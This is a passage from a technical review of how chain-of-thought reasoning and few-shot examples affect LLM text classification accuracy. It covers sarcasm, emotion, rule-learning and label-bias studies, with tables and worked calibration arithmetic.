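GPT-5.2's best accuracy on iSarcasmEval was 87.4%, with a macro-F1 of 79.3. The formula gives $s = 0.62$, which means that correctly labelled tweets from one class make up 12.5% of the dataset and correctly labelled tweets from the other make up 74.9%. The larger class, presumably "not sarcastic", must therefore contain at least 74.9% of the 1,400 tweets. A program that gave every tweet that label would be at least that accurate.

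For Gemma-3-4B's direct answers, accuracy and macro-F1 are equal, so $s$ is zero and the model got about 200 tweets right in each class. But there are at least 1,048 tweets that are not sarcastic. Gemma recognised about 200 of them and called the others sarcastic. The same calculation for five of the models gives these counts, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Model | Sarcastic tweets right, direct | Sarcastic tweets right, chain of thought | Other tweets right, direct | Other tweets right, chain of thought |
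|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 200 | 190 | 200 | 510 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 170 | 250 | 650 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 190 | 190 | 590 | 590 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 190 | 990 | 590 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 180 | 190 | 640 | 750 |

With reasoning, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B found slightly fewer of the sarcastic tweets, so their whole gain comes from calling fewer ordinary tweets sarcastic. Llama-3.1-8B lost ten points because reasoning made it use the label "sarcastic" more often. It rarely used that label when answering directly. After a chain of thought, it found almost twice as many sarcastic tweets but also mislabelled about 400 more ordinary ones.

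Chain-of-thought reasoning narrowed the range of the four small models' accuracies from 29–78% to 50–59%. These accuracies are well below the 75% or more that a model would get by always answering "not sarcastic". With reasoning, the models' macro-F1 scores were between 47 and 53, only slightly above the 43 to 46 for that constant answer.

The irony dataset has the same problem. When they answered directly, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B each classified about 310 tweets correctly in one class, but in the other class Gemma got only about 55 right and Qwen about 75.

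Reasoning may still have improved the model's ability to recognise sarcasm. When a model stops labelling nearly every tweet sarcastic, it may have become better at distinguishing sarcastic tweets from others, or it may only have a higher threshold for using the label. Separating these explanations would require the model's scores for each tweet, but the benchmark provides only labels. If the problem is mostly a skewed default, however, it can be corrected with less computation than generating a chain of thought for every tweet.

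The DeepSeek-V3.2 results are better evidence for Guo and colleagues' claim. With a plain chain of thought, the model classified more tweets correctly in both classes. With the long one, the number of ordinary tweets it got right rose again, to about 800, with no loss on sarcastic ones. If the model had only become more or less likely to label tweets sarcastic, one count would normally have risen while the other fell, so reasoning does seem to have helped it tell sarcasm from sincerity.

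### Sentiment and emotion

On sentiment, models had little room to improve. All nine scored between 91 and 96 on SST-2 when answering directly, and a plain chain of thought changed no model's score by more than 2.3 points. Reasoning might help more when a review contains mixed feelings. Zheng, Zhao and Li (2025) tested this in *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis*, using longer laptop and restaurant reviews that discuss at least two aspects, such as build quality and battery life, and change sentiment at least twice. They gave the model between 1 and 18 worked examples and asked for the overall sentiment, either at once or after going through the aspects one at a time.

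Step-by-step reasoning greatly raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, in some settings. With one example in the prompt, its accuracy on laptop reviews with implicit sentiment rose from 0.24 to 0.62. For the larger models (Gemma-2 at 9B and 27B, and Llama-3 8B), reasoning made little difference overall, and its effect shrank as the number of examples grew. On restaurant reviews with explicit sentiment, Gemma-2-27B gained 0.18 with one example and nothing with 18. Some of the gain with few examples may come from showing the model more clearly what the task is, which additional examples do just as well.

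These datasets label each aspect of a review, not the review as a whole, so Zheng and colleagues used a weighted majority vote of the models they were testing as the correct label. "Accuracy" in their results therefore means agreement with that vote. If reasoning led one model to a better reading than the rest, that reading would count as an error. Direct answers from the larger models also scored above 0.95, so there was little room for improvement. The study's results agree with those on SST-2 but add little support for them.

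When the labels are more specific than positive and negative, reasoning can lower accuracy. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people say how they feel, and hid the emotion word. For example, a post with "afraid" hidden might begin "Feeling ___ after getting a role in a movie" and go on to explain that the writer has no acting experience. The model had to supply the hidden word, which was one of 251 in the dataset. This is close to emotion labelling with very fine categories, but it is not quite classification because the model did not see a list of labels.

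Seven models averaged 21.0% exact matches when answering directly and 17.1% when told to think step by step. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B barely changed, and the other five got significantly worse. Part of the drop came from failures to follow the format. The three Gemma-2 models gave a valid answer 99.9% of the time without reasoning and only 76% with it. But Llama-3.1-70B's score also fell, from 26.4% to 19.8%, and Shu and colleagues note that larger models could get worse without giving fewer valid answers.

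Exact matching counts "grateful" as wrong when the writer said "thankful", so Shu and colleagues also compared words by the basic emotions that people associate with them, which lets "angry" match "furious". Reasoning lowered that score too. However, a word that doesn't match the writer's can still be a reasonable reading of the post. Shu and colleagues took 213 posts on which GPT-4o's word and the writer's word differed in their basic emotions, and asked three emotion researchers to choose between the two without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the researchers preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. GPT-4o had seen similar examples and had not reasoned first, so the vote is not evidence that its chain-of-thought answers were better than their scores suggest.

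Duong, Luong and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict these studies in *CHEER-Ekman*. They report that chain-of-thought reasoning significantly improves the detection of embodied emotion, which is emotion that shows in the body, as when someone stamps their feet in frustration. The task is to decide whether a body part in a sentence expresses emotion, which it does in about 18% of the 7,300 sentences.

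Their main results do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because they compare 8B models that reason with 70B models that answer directly. The best 8B model, which was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, reached a macro-F1 of 67.5 with a two-step chain of thought, a good score for its size. Its 70B relative reached 74.2 without one. The main results do not include the same 8B model answering directly, so it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed to its score.

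Label bias also appears here. With the original technical instructions, Llama-3.1-70B caught 99.6% of the positive cases, but only 21.5% of the sentences it flagged were positive, which is barely better than flagging everything. When Duong and colleagues rewrote the instructions in plain language, the model's macro-F1 rose from 37.2 to 66.7 without any reasoning, a larger gain than any model in *TextReasoningBench* got from a plain chain of thought.

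The paper also reports that three reasoning steps work better than two. For Llama-3.1-8B, the third step raised macro-F1 from 53.4 to 54.8, but F1 on embodied emotion fell from 39.6 to 34.0. With the third step, the model flagged fewer sentences, which improved results on the many neutral ones but made it worse at finding embodied emotion.

The tasks grouped as "subjective" differ in ways that may explain these results. The wording of a film review usually conveys the sentiment, so a model can identify it without writing out its reasoning. The intended meaning of a sarcastic remark differs from its literal meaning, so it can help to write down the situation and compare it with the literal meaning. The Reddit task depends on which word one person happened to choose, and reasoning about the post may produce an apt description of the feeling without producing that word. This explanation is conjecture,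 but it fits the results better than simply dividing the tasks into objective and subjective.

### Models that already reason

"Let's think step by step" may no longer do anything for a model with built-in reasoning. *TextReasoningBench* offers some indirect evidence. Estimates based on its efficiency scores indicate that, for each tweet in iSarcasmEval, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 60 tokens when answering directly, 300 with a plain chain of thought and 970 with a long one. Gemini-2.5-Flash used about 550 even when told to answer directly, which suggests that it was reasoning anyway.

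The prompt and a one-word label come to far fewer tokens than that. Gemini's built-in reasoning was most likely running in the "direct" condition too, in which case the benchmark compares built-in reasoning with and without the phrase for this model. Adding the phrase brought Gemini to about 750 tokens per tweet. Its macro-F1 rose by 0.3 points on TREC-QC and fell on the other four datasets, by as much as 4.6 points on irony. If Gemini was already reasoning without the phrase, adding it was of little use at best.

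For GPT-5.2, the phrase doubled the number of tokens and changed macro-F1 by between −1.2 and +0.3 points, depending on the dataset. It also had the highest direct score on all five datasets, tying with Qwen3-Max on AG News, so it had less room to improve than the other models.

A long chain of thought helped more than the phrase did, at least on sarcasm. Kimi-K2 rose from 56.4 to 68.9, DeepSeek-V3.2 by 10 points and GPT-5.2 from 75.0 to 79.4. Kimi-K2 got a few more sarcastic tweets wrong despite its overall gain, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 improved on both classes. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max each lost a little under one point. Gemini had probably been reasoning in every condition. Qwen3-Max used only about 130 tokens per tweet in the "long" condition, compared with roughly 220 in its ordinary chain of thought, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning.

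## When does reasoning before answering lower accuracy?

Reasoning lowers accuracy most clearly when a model has to learn a category from examples and the rule behind it is hard to put into words. On one artificial task like this, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 23 points. Long reasoning can also hurt when the prompt contains irrelevant details, although researchers designed the clearest cases to expose this problem. On emotion and moral labels, reasoning mostly fails to improve accuracy rather than lowering it. Shifts in label bias are a separate problem, and they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's sarcasm score by ten points in *TextReasoningBench*.

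### Tasks that people do worse when they think in words

Sprague and colleagues found nothing that predicted when reasoning would help on questions without mathematics. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when reasoning would lower accuracy, using psychology experiments in which people did worse on a task when they put their thinking into words. They sorted these experiments into six types and turned the most representative experiment of each type into a much larger test for models.

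The researchers expected models to share only some human weaknesses. Faces are hard to describe in words, so a model that reasons in words should have the same trouble as a person. But people also choose badly among many options because their working memory is limited, and a model should not share this problem because it can look back at the whole prompt.

Reasoning clearly lowered accuracy on three of the six tasks. The task closest to text classification uses an artificial grammar, a small diagram of permitted letter sequences that generates strings such as DGBDC. People can learn to recognise valid strings without being able to explain how, and in some studies they do worse when told to look for the rules. Liu and colleagues showed each model 15 valid strings and asked whether a new one followed the same rules. Half of the 4,400 test strings were valid and the other half had one letter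 changed, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Direct answering (%) | Prompted chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the exception, but its accuracy gain is not statistically significant. In one incorrect answer, GPT-4o wrote that all the example strings had seven letters and rejected DGBDQC because it has six. The string was valid, and nine of the 15 examples had only five or six letters.

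The abstract reports a larger loss, 36.3 points, but that figure compares two different models. On a subset of 440 strings, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly. Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's built-in reasoning, so they had no direct score for that model. In another test on 440 strings, apparently the same ones, prompting GPT-4o for a chain of thought lowered its accuracy from 94.0% to 62.5%. That is a loss of 31.5 points within one model, so about five of the 36.3 points come from the difference between the models. GPT-4o's direct answers were also more accurate on this subset than on the full set, so its 23-point loss on all 4,400 strings is a better estimate of the effect of reasoning.

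Better reasoning instructions helped only a little. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a good strategy for these grammars, its accuracy with reasoning rose to 68.4%. Reasoning still lowered accuracy when the grammars were somewhat simpler. The loss disappeared only with the simplest grammars, where GPT-4o was always right with or without reasoning.

Reasoning also lowered accuracy on an image task in which a model had to find a person's face among five similar ones. All six vision models did worse, though the drop was not significant for one of them.

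The remaining failure came from a classification task whose main rule had exceptions. The model sorted ten vehicles into two classes, learned after each guess whether it was right, and went through the list up to 15 times. The climate a vehicle drove in ("drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles") predicted the right class for about eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model that matched plates to classes could get all ten right. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average to learn the classes when it answered directly and 12.5 with a chain of thought. After 15 passes with reasoning, it got only about eight vehicles right, the same number it would have got using climate alone. On the first pass, before it had seen any plate twice, it was more accurate with reasoning than without.

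Matching plates is more like looking up an answer than classifying, and in real labelling work the same item seldom comes back. But Liu and colleagues also tested a version with a usable rule, in which a 0 or 1 replaced the plate and always gave the class. When GPT-4o answered directly, it achieved a perfect pass within two attempts on average. When it reasoned first, it failed to do so within seven attempts in 29 of 30 trials. The rule is easy to put into words, so the limits of language cannot fully explain these failures. The climate descriptions probably gave the model a more natural basis for reasoning than an unexplained digit did. In the original version, detailed instructions to check the plates removed the difference between the two prompts.

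Results on the other three tasks were mixed:

- **Logic:** The model judged whether two statements could both be true. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, but Gemini 1.5 Pro lost five points.
- **Apartments:** The model chose the best of four apartments, each described by 80 features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points, depending on how close the options were.
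- **Tilted glasses:** The model estimated water levels from a picture. Reasoning made no significant difference.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to things models have and people lack, such as extensive exposure to formal logic and access to every feature in the prompt. They also acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever makes people fail.

To check whether psychology identifies tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy better than chance does, they compared their 50 results with random samples from 378 results by Sprague and colleagues. None of 100,000 samples had as large an average loss in accuracy. But this is a weak test, because many of Sprague and colleagues' tests involve mathematics, where reasoning usually helps.

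It is not known whether current models still lose accuracy on the letter strings, since the newest model in the study was o1-preview. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether reasoning, if it weakens a model's use of statistical associations, might also weaken social stereotypes. Reasoning reduced measured bias in some cases, but the experiments also showed limits to the parallel with grammar learning.

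### Patterns that a model can apply but not state

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on many more tasks that require working out a rule from examples. The nine datasets contain pairs of inputs and outputs, such as grids, lists of numbers, and sentences with their translations into an artificial language. The models had to produce the output for a new input. A few-shot classification prompt can also require the model to work out the rule from examples, but these tasks are not classification because the answer is a whole grid or sentence.

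Zheng and colleagues found that direct answering beat prompted chain of thought by an average of 5.1 percentage points. This was a relative gain of 20.4%, which implies accuracies of about 30% and 25%. The gap was widest on the symbolic puzzles, and it grew with the number of examples on the two datasets where they varied that number. The largest models sometimes did as well with chain of thought as without it. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested older models and also found no overall benefit from chain of thought on abstract patterns.

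Zheng and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy by distinguishing two processes. In explicit reasoning, the model writes down a rule and applies it. In implicit reasoning, it continues the pattern of the examples without stating a rule, as it does when it answers directly. They argue that both processes contribute to the answer a model gives after a chain of thought. The written rule is often wrong, and the reasoning text comes between the examples and the answer, which weakens the implicit process.

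To measure the effect of the distance between the examples and the answer, Zheng and colleagues had six models write irrelevant text before answering, either reciting one to eight Shakespeare sonnets or counting down from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as this text got longer. They then moved each model's real reasoning to before the examples in the prompt, so that the examples were close to the answer again, and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy rose substantially, though not to the level of direct answering without any reasoning. On two datasets, irrelevant text lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, even when the irrelevant text was longer. Distance therefore explains part of the loss, and the content of the reasoning must explain some of the rest.

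The content of the reasoning was tested on two datasets with checkable rules. The models were worse at finding a rule than at applying one they were given. On MiniSCAN, a set of made-up commands to translate, they succeeded at both steps on only 5.3% of items, but answered 16.7% correctly after a chain of thought. At least two thirds of the correct answers therefore came on items where the model had failed at least one step.

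Among correct answers given after reasoning, cases with a wrong stated rule and a right direct answer outnumbered cases with a right stated rule and a wrong direct answer by 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN and 7.5 to 1 on the number lists. Zheng and colleagues conclude that implicit reasoning often leads to the right answer despite a wrong stated rule. This is plausible, but they measured implicit reasoning with a separate direct prompt, so they did not observe it inside the chain of thought.

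Models with built-in reasoning did no better overall on three datasets. The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, because DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model, from the same base model as V3. R1 averaged 26.8%, and V3 averaged 26.5% with direct answers. R1 scored 6.5 points higher on RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles converted to numbers and symbols, and 6.8 points lower on COGS, which asks for sentences in a formal notation. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 18.7%, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B averaged 13.5%. The reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens as the models that answered directly.

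Part of this evidence is out of date. One of the nine datasets was ARC, the set of grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation's July 2026 post *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model scored 97.5% on it. A single score does not show how much reasoning contributed, but an inability to find the rule can no longer explain why models in general fail these puzzles.

Hidden exceptions may be a more lasting problem. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models had to work out the rules of altered games. Most scored above 90% on the ordinary rules. On one hidden chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reached 55% to 65%, but their reasoning counterparts stayed below 25%. This resembles the vehicle task, where the model followed a plausible general rule and neglected the exceptions.

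The gap between applying a rule and stating it also appears in newer models. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) used text games to test models including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. Some models that almost entirely failed to identify a game's rule still succeeded more often than people who understood it equally badly. One possible explanation given in the paper is that the models copied what had worked earlier in the prompt, which is simpler than a hidden process of inference. These results do not show whether reasoning made the models less accurate than answering directly would have.

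### Strong priors on subjective labels

A model's prior here means the labels it tends to give because of its training, before it sees any examples. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, tested whether examples with reasoning written by two experts could change those labels. They used 100 texts from GoEmotions, with its 27 emotions merged into seven groups, and 100 from a corpus labelled for moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. A text could have several labels.

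With chain of thought, the smallest model improved a lot on emotions, but the larger ones gained little or nothing on either dataset. Chochlakis and colleagues call this a failure of chain of thought, but a lack of improvement does not show that reasoning lowers accuracy on subjective labels.

Their main experiment scrambled the examples. A normal prompt contains matched sets of text $x$, labels $y$ and reasoning $z$, drawn from $p(x, y, z)$. In the scrambled prompt, each part comes from a different place:

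$$p^I(x, y, z) = p(x)\,p(y)\,p(z)$$

A text about a lost dog might then come with reasoning about a promotion and the label "anger". Scrambling the examples should change a model's answers a lot if the model is learning from them, but it changed the larger models' answers surprisingly little. Their answers after correct examples were more similar to their answers after scrambled ones than to the human labels. The models relied more on their prior than on the examples, but the experiment does not show that they ignored the text they were labelling.

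Readers would not have spotted the problem from the reasoning. The experts judged GPT-4o's reasoning relevant and plausible for 95% of the emotion texts after correct examples and 89% after scrambled ones. They also noticed that models routinely missed sarcasm while still reasoning coherently.

Noise in the human labels may explain part of the result. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a Cohen's kappa of 27% for GoEmotions, where 0% is the agreement between annotators expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. Even if a consistent model learns all it can from the examples, its answers will match each other more often than they match labels this noisy.

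Other studies also suggest that reasoning brings little or no gain. *Reasoning in Conversation* (2024) found that chain-of-thought methods had limited performance on subjective tasks, including rhetoric and stance. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) compared human and model judgements of whether a passage makes a moral appeal. Prompts that asked for an explanation made the models agree more with each other but did not improve their predictive performance. The models' labels were also closer to those of students than to those of experts on the project, who knew the definitions better and found moral appeals much more often.

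*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes related cases in models that use search tools. In these cases, the model made a strong assumption while reasoning and then searched for confirmation of it, while the version without reasoning used a neutral query and found the answer.

Newer models may be less limited by their priors. DeepSeek-V3.2 got better at telling sarcastic tweets from sincere ones when it used a long chain of thought, whereas the models Chochlakis and colleagues tested kept missing sarcasm. No comparable result is known for newer models on their scrambling test, which they ran on models released up to 2024.

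### Too much reasoning

In models with built-in reasoning, the length of the reasoning can affect accuracy, as can whether the model reasons at all. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. In controlled runs, they varied the amount of reasoning with instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and matching token budgets. In natural runs, they set no budget, sampled five responses per question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

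One task would be trivial without its distractors. The prompt might begin with "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits there are, and the answer is always two. One to five irrelevant items separate the opening from the question, either sentences with numbers such as probabilities or snippets of Python code.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions with numerical distractors, and to about 80% on the code version in the controlled runs. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest when there were five numerical distractors. OpenAI's o3 was steadier with numerical distractors, and its accuracy on the code version rose with reasoning length in the controlled runs. Gema and colleagues found that the models that failed often considered the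 simple answer in their reasoning, then returned to the distractors and tried to use them.

R1's large drop in accuracy appeared only in the natural runs. These runs compare responses to the same question, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the drop. But the model may already have been confused, and that confusion could have caused both the long response and the error. The controlled runs are better evidence that length causes errors, and Opus 4 lost accuracy in those too.

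Longer reasoning can also make a model rely more on spurious features. In a more realistic task, Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades on a scale of 0 to 10 from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predicted the grades less well. Results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved with more reasoning. Giving the models eight or 16 examples with real grades kept their predictions tied to study hours and removed most of the effect.

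These tasks are not typical, because Gema and colleagues designed them to find failures. On several standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences added to the problems, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning.

The same tendency appears on other tasks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also compared shorter and longer responses, using four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer responses were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. With misleading passages added, they were less accurate on every benchmark and with every model. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on questions about what other people believe or intend, long reasoning was associated with failure and moderate reasoning did best. Limiting reasoning tokens helped on these questions, which is some evidence that length was a cause of the failures.

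*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Researchers agree less about why. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites the explanation that each step adds some risk of error, and a finding that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. Its own explanation is that the model runs out of attention capacity. Under either explanation, giving a capable model a larger reasoning budget on an easy labelling task may lower its accuracy.

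### Signs to look for in advance

A useful first check is whether an experienced annotator can explain how to assign the labels clearly enough for a colleague to label new items well from the explanation alone. If so, the model has a rule to reason from. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) reports a gain of 21.8 points from reasoning on decisions under company policies, where such rules exist. If the annotator can only offer more examples, the task is closer to the letter strings, and direct answering is the safer starting point.

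Even when a rule fits most cases, reasoning can lower accuracy on the exceptions. Suppose 80% of messages that mention a refund are complaints and the rest are routine questions. A model that reasons may treat the mention of a refund as the deciding feature, as GPT-4o did with a feature of the climate descriptions, and label the questions as complaints. If accuracy levels off near 80%, the model may be getting the exceptions wrong, which scoring them separately would show.

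For subjective labels, it helps to measure how often annotators agree and then scramble the examples in the prompt. If the model's answers barely change, it is relying on its prior, and adding worked reasoning to those examples is unlikely to bring its answers closer to the annotators' labels.

Irrelevant material is easier to spot. It includes quoted threads, figures, code, and details the model may try to explain even though they don't bear on the label. The risk that reasoning will lower accuracy is greatest when direct answers are already nearly perfect, since reasoning then has little to add. Anyone who already samples several responses per item can check whether the longest are the least accurate without generating more. If they are, a smaller reasoning budget is worth testing.

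Reasoning is more promising for sarcasm, veiled threats and other texts whose literal meaning is misleading. *BrainBench* (2026) tested models on commonsense questions and found that extended reasoning helped with social intent but lowered accuracy on some questions about physics and the scope of a phrase, where the first answer was sometimes right.

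## What do labelled examples in the prompt add?

Labelled examples show a model which labels exist and how to format an answer, but a clear instruction can often do that too. Examples add more when they resemble the text to be classified. On medical abstracts, three similar examples improved a model's ranking of the texts by about 30%, while three random ones made no difference. Examples can also shift a model's bias towards particular labels. They improve accuracy more reliably than they improve calibration.

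### What an example can convey

The few-shot prompt about sarcasm conveys four things: the label set ("sarcastic" and "not sarcastic"), the format (a label follows each text), the kind of input to expect (short remarks about daily life), and the mapping from input to label (which remarks count as sarcastic).

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that giving the examples correct labels had surprisingly little effect on the performance of the models of the time. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same label set, macro-F1 on the classification tasks fell by only 2.6 points on average.

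With two classes, random labels are right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried examples whose labels were all wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples. Other changes often lowered scores more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. They concluded that the models learned the mapping from text to label mostly in training and used the examples to identify the task.

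One reason for caution is that several of these models were hardly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct examples, so they had little accuracy to lose when the labels were wrong.

In later experiments, the finding held only for labels whose meaning the model already knew. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a vehicle task in which the class names did not reveal which vehicles belonged in each class. When the model answered directly, it soon learned where all ten belonged, which it could only have done by using the labels it had seen. But when Chochlakis and colleagues scrambled examples with familiar labels such as "anger", the larger models' answers changed little.

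### When the instruction already names the labels

If examples mostly convey the label set and the format, an instruction that states both should reduce the need for them. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, as part of a study of prompt sensitivity (how much a model's accuracy changes with the prompt's wording). They used three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and wrote ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts for each task. The minimal prompts contained the text and a place for the label, and the instruction prompts also described the task and listed the labels.

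Instructions helped a lot in some cases. On film reviews (SST-2), the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 69.2% accuracy over the ten minimal prompts and 85.4% with instruction prompts, and the standard deviation fell from 7.3 to 4.3 points. But all three base models did worse with instructions when classifying news topics (AG News). Pecher and colleagues attribute a significant portion of prompt sensitivity to underspecified prompts, but they do not quantify that portion. The AG News results suggest that it varies a good deal between tasks.

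Their data do show why minimal prompts are fragile. With those prompts on SST-2, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave "negative" an average probability of 0.6% and "positive" 1.9%. The other 97% or so went to words that were not labels. Rescaling the two figures to add up to 1, as is usual when reading token probabilities, turns them into about 25% and 75%, which looks like a clear preference. Prompts that gave the labels a higher raw probability also tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.76 depending on the model, so the raw probabilities are worth checking before rescaling.

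Adding two examples per class gave the most consistent improvement, and it helped about as much as correcting label bias. Doing both helped only slightly more than either alone, so they probably fix much the same problem.

I would trust this result for minimal prompts but not for instruction prompts. With instruction prompts on SST-2 and AG News, the average label probabilities are almost identical with and without examples. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average probabilities of "negative" are 0.2275 and 0.2279. Adding several examples would normally change the probabilities more than that, so the examples may not have reached the model in those runs.

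### How many examples, and which ones?

Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, studied a harder task. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters read abstracts of medical articles and decided whether each article should go forward in a systematic review, a structured survey of the research on a question. The models answered "yes" or "no" directly. The 15 reviews each covered a different group of drugs, and between 2% and 35% of the abstracts belonged, depending on the review.

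The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how well the token probabilities rank relevant abstracts above irrelevant ones. A random ranking would score about 0.19 here. The table also gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which scores the labels produced with a 0.5 threshold for "yes". It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance. I calculated the MCC averages from the results for each review.

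| Examples in the prompt | AUPRC (ranking) | MCC (labels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.363 | 0.171 |
| One similar | 0.428 | 0.193 |
| Two similar | 0.452 | 0.171 |
| Three similar | 0.468 | 0.161 |
| Four similar | 0.466 | 0.160 |
| Three random | 0.357 | 0.169 |
| Three similar, always two "no" and one "yes" | 0.384 | 0.141 |

"Similar" examples are the labelled abstracts closest in meaning to the new one, as measured by a separate model that turns texts into vectors. The first similar example improved the ranking most, and the fourth added nothing. Three random examples were no better than none, although they showed the label set, the format and the kind of input as well as similar examples did.

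Without the fixed mix of labels, the same method of finding similar abstracts scored 0.470 (last row of the table), but most of the gain disappeared when the mix was fixed. If reviewers rejected all three of an abstract's closest neighbours, they probably rejected that abstract too, and a model can pick this up from the labels unless their mix is fixed. So the labels probably did matter here, unlike in most of the experiments by Min and colleagues. Repeating the test with wrong labels would show whether they did. The fixed mix also always put the "yes" example last, so the order may have affected the score too.

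Someone has to label a large collection of texts before similar examples can be chosen from it. About 80% of the available abstracts served as an example for at least one new text. Proboszcz and Cichosz also trained a random forest, a conventional classifier made of many decision trees, on the same labelled abstracts. After tuning, it reached an AUPRC of 0.556, compared with 0.495 for the best language model. When hundreds of labelled texts are available, a conventional classifier is worth trying before any of them go into a prompt.

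The two measures in the table also give different results. Going from one example to three improved the ranking but made the labels worse. The models accepted far too many abstracts. With no examples, they accepted 92% of the relevant abstracts, but only 24% of the abstracts they accepted were relevant. Mistral 7B was the extreme case. With three similar examples, it ranked the abstracts fairly well, with an AUPRC of 0.456, close to the other open models, but its MCC was only 0.03 because it accepted almost all of them.

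### Label bias and how to correct it

Zhao and colleagues described three sources of label bias in few-shot prompts in 2021:

- **Majority effect:** If three of four examples are sarcastic, the model becomes more likely to answer "sarcastic".
- **Recency effect:** The labels of the last examples count for more than those of earlier ones, so the same examples in a different order can produce a different answer.
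- **Common-token effect:** Some words are more frequent than others in the text on which developers trained the model, and a frequent word has a head start as a label.

The effects can add up or cancel out. Choosing a balanced set of examples deals with the majority effect but leaves the other two.

The correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed, contextual calibration, measures the total bias without separating its sources. One keeps the prompt and its examples but leaves the text to be classified empty. Any preference that the model still shows must come from the prompt or from its training. Suppose that it gives "sarcastic" 0.7 and "not sarcastic" 0.3 on the empty text, and then 0.6 and 0.4 on a real post. One divides each probability by its value on the empty text:

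$$\frac{0.6}{0.7} = 0.857, \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.3} = 1.333$$

The results add up to 2.190, so dividing by that total turns them back into probabilities:

$$\frac{0.857}{2.190} = 0.39, \qquad \frac{1.333}{2.190} = 0.61$$

The label changes to "not sarcastic". The post made the model less likely to answer "sarcastic" than it was with no text, but the model's bias towards that answer hid this. A post that started at 0.9 would end at 0.79 and keep its label.

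With two labels, the correction amounts to moving the threshold for "sarcastic" from 0.5 to 0.7. It leaves the ranking of the posts unchanged, so it can only help a model that ranks texts well but labels them badly, such as Mistral 7B. It also assumes that an unbiased model would give both labels equal probability for an empty text. When Pecher and colleagues compared several neutral inputs, the empty one worked best on average.

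Despite its name, contextual calibration does not aim to make confidence match accuracy.

### Recovering labels from collapsed scores

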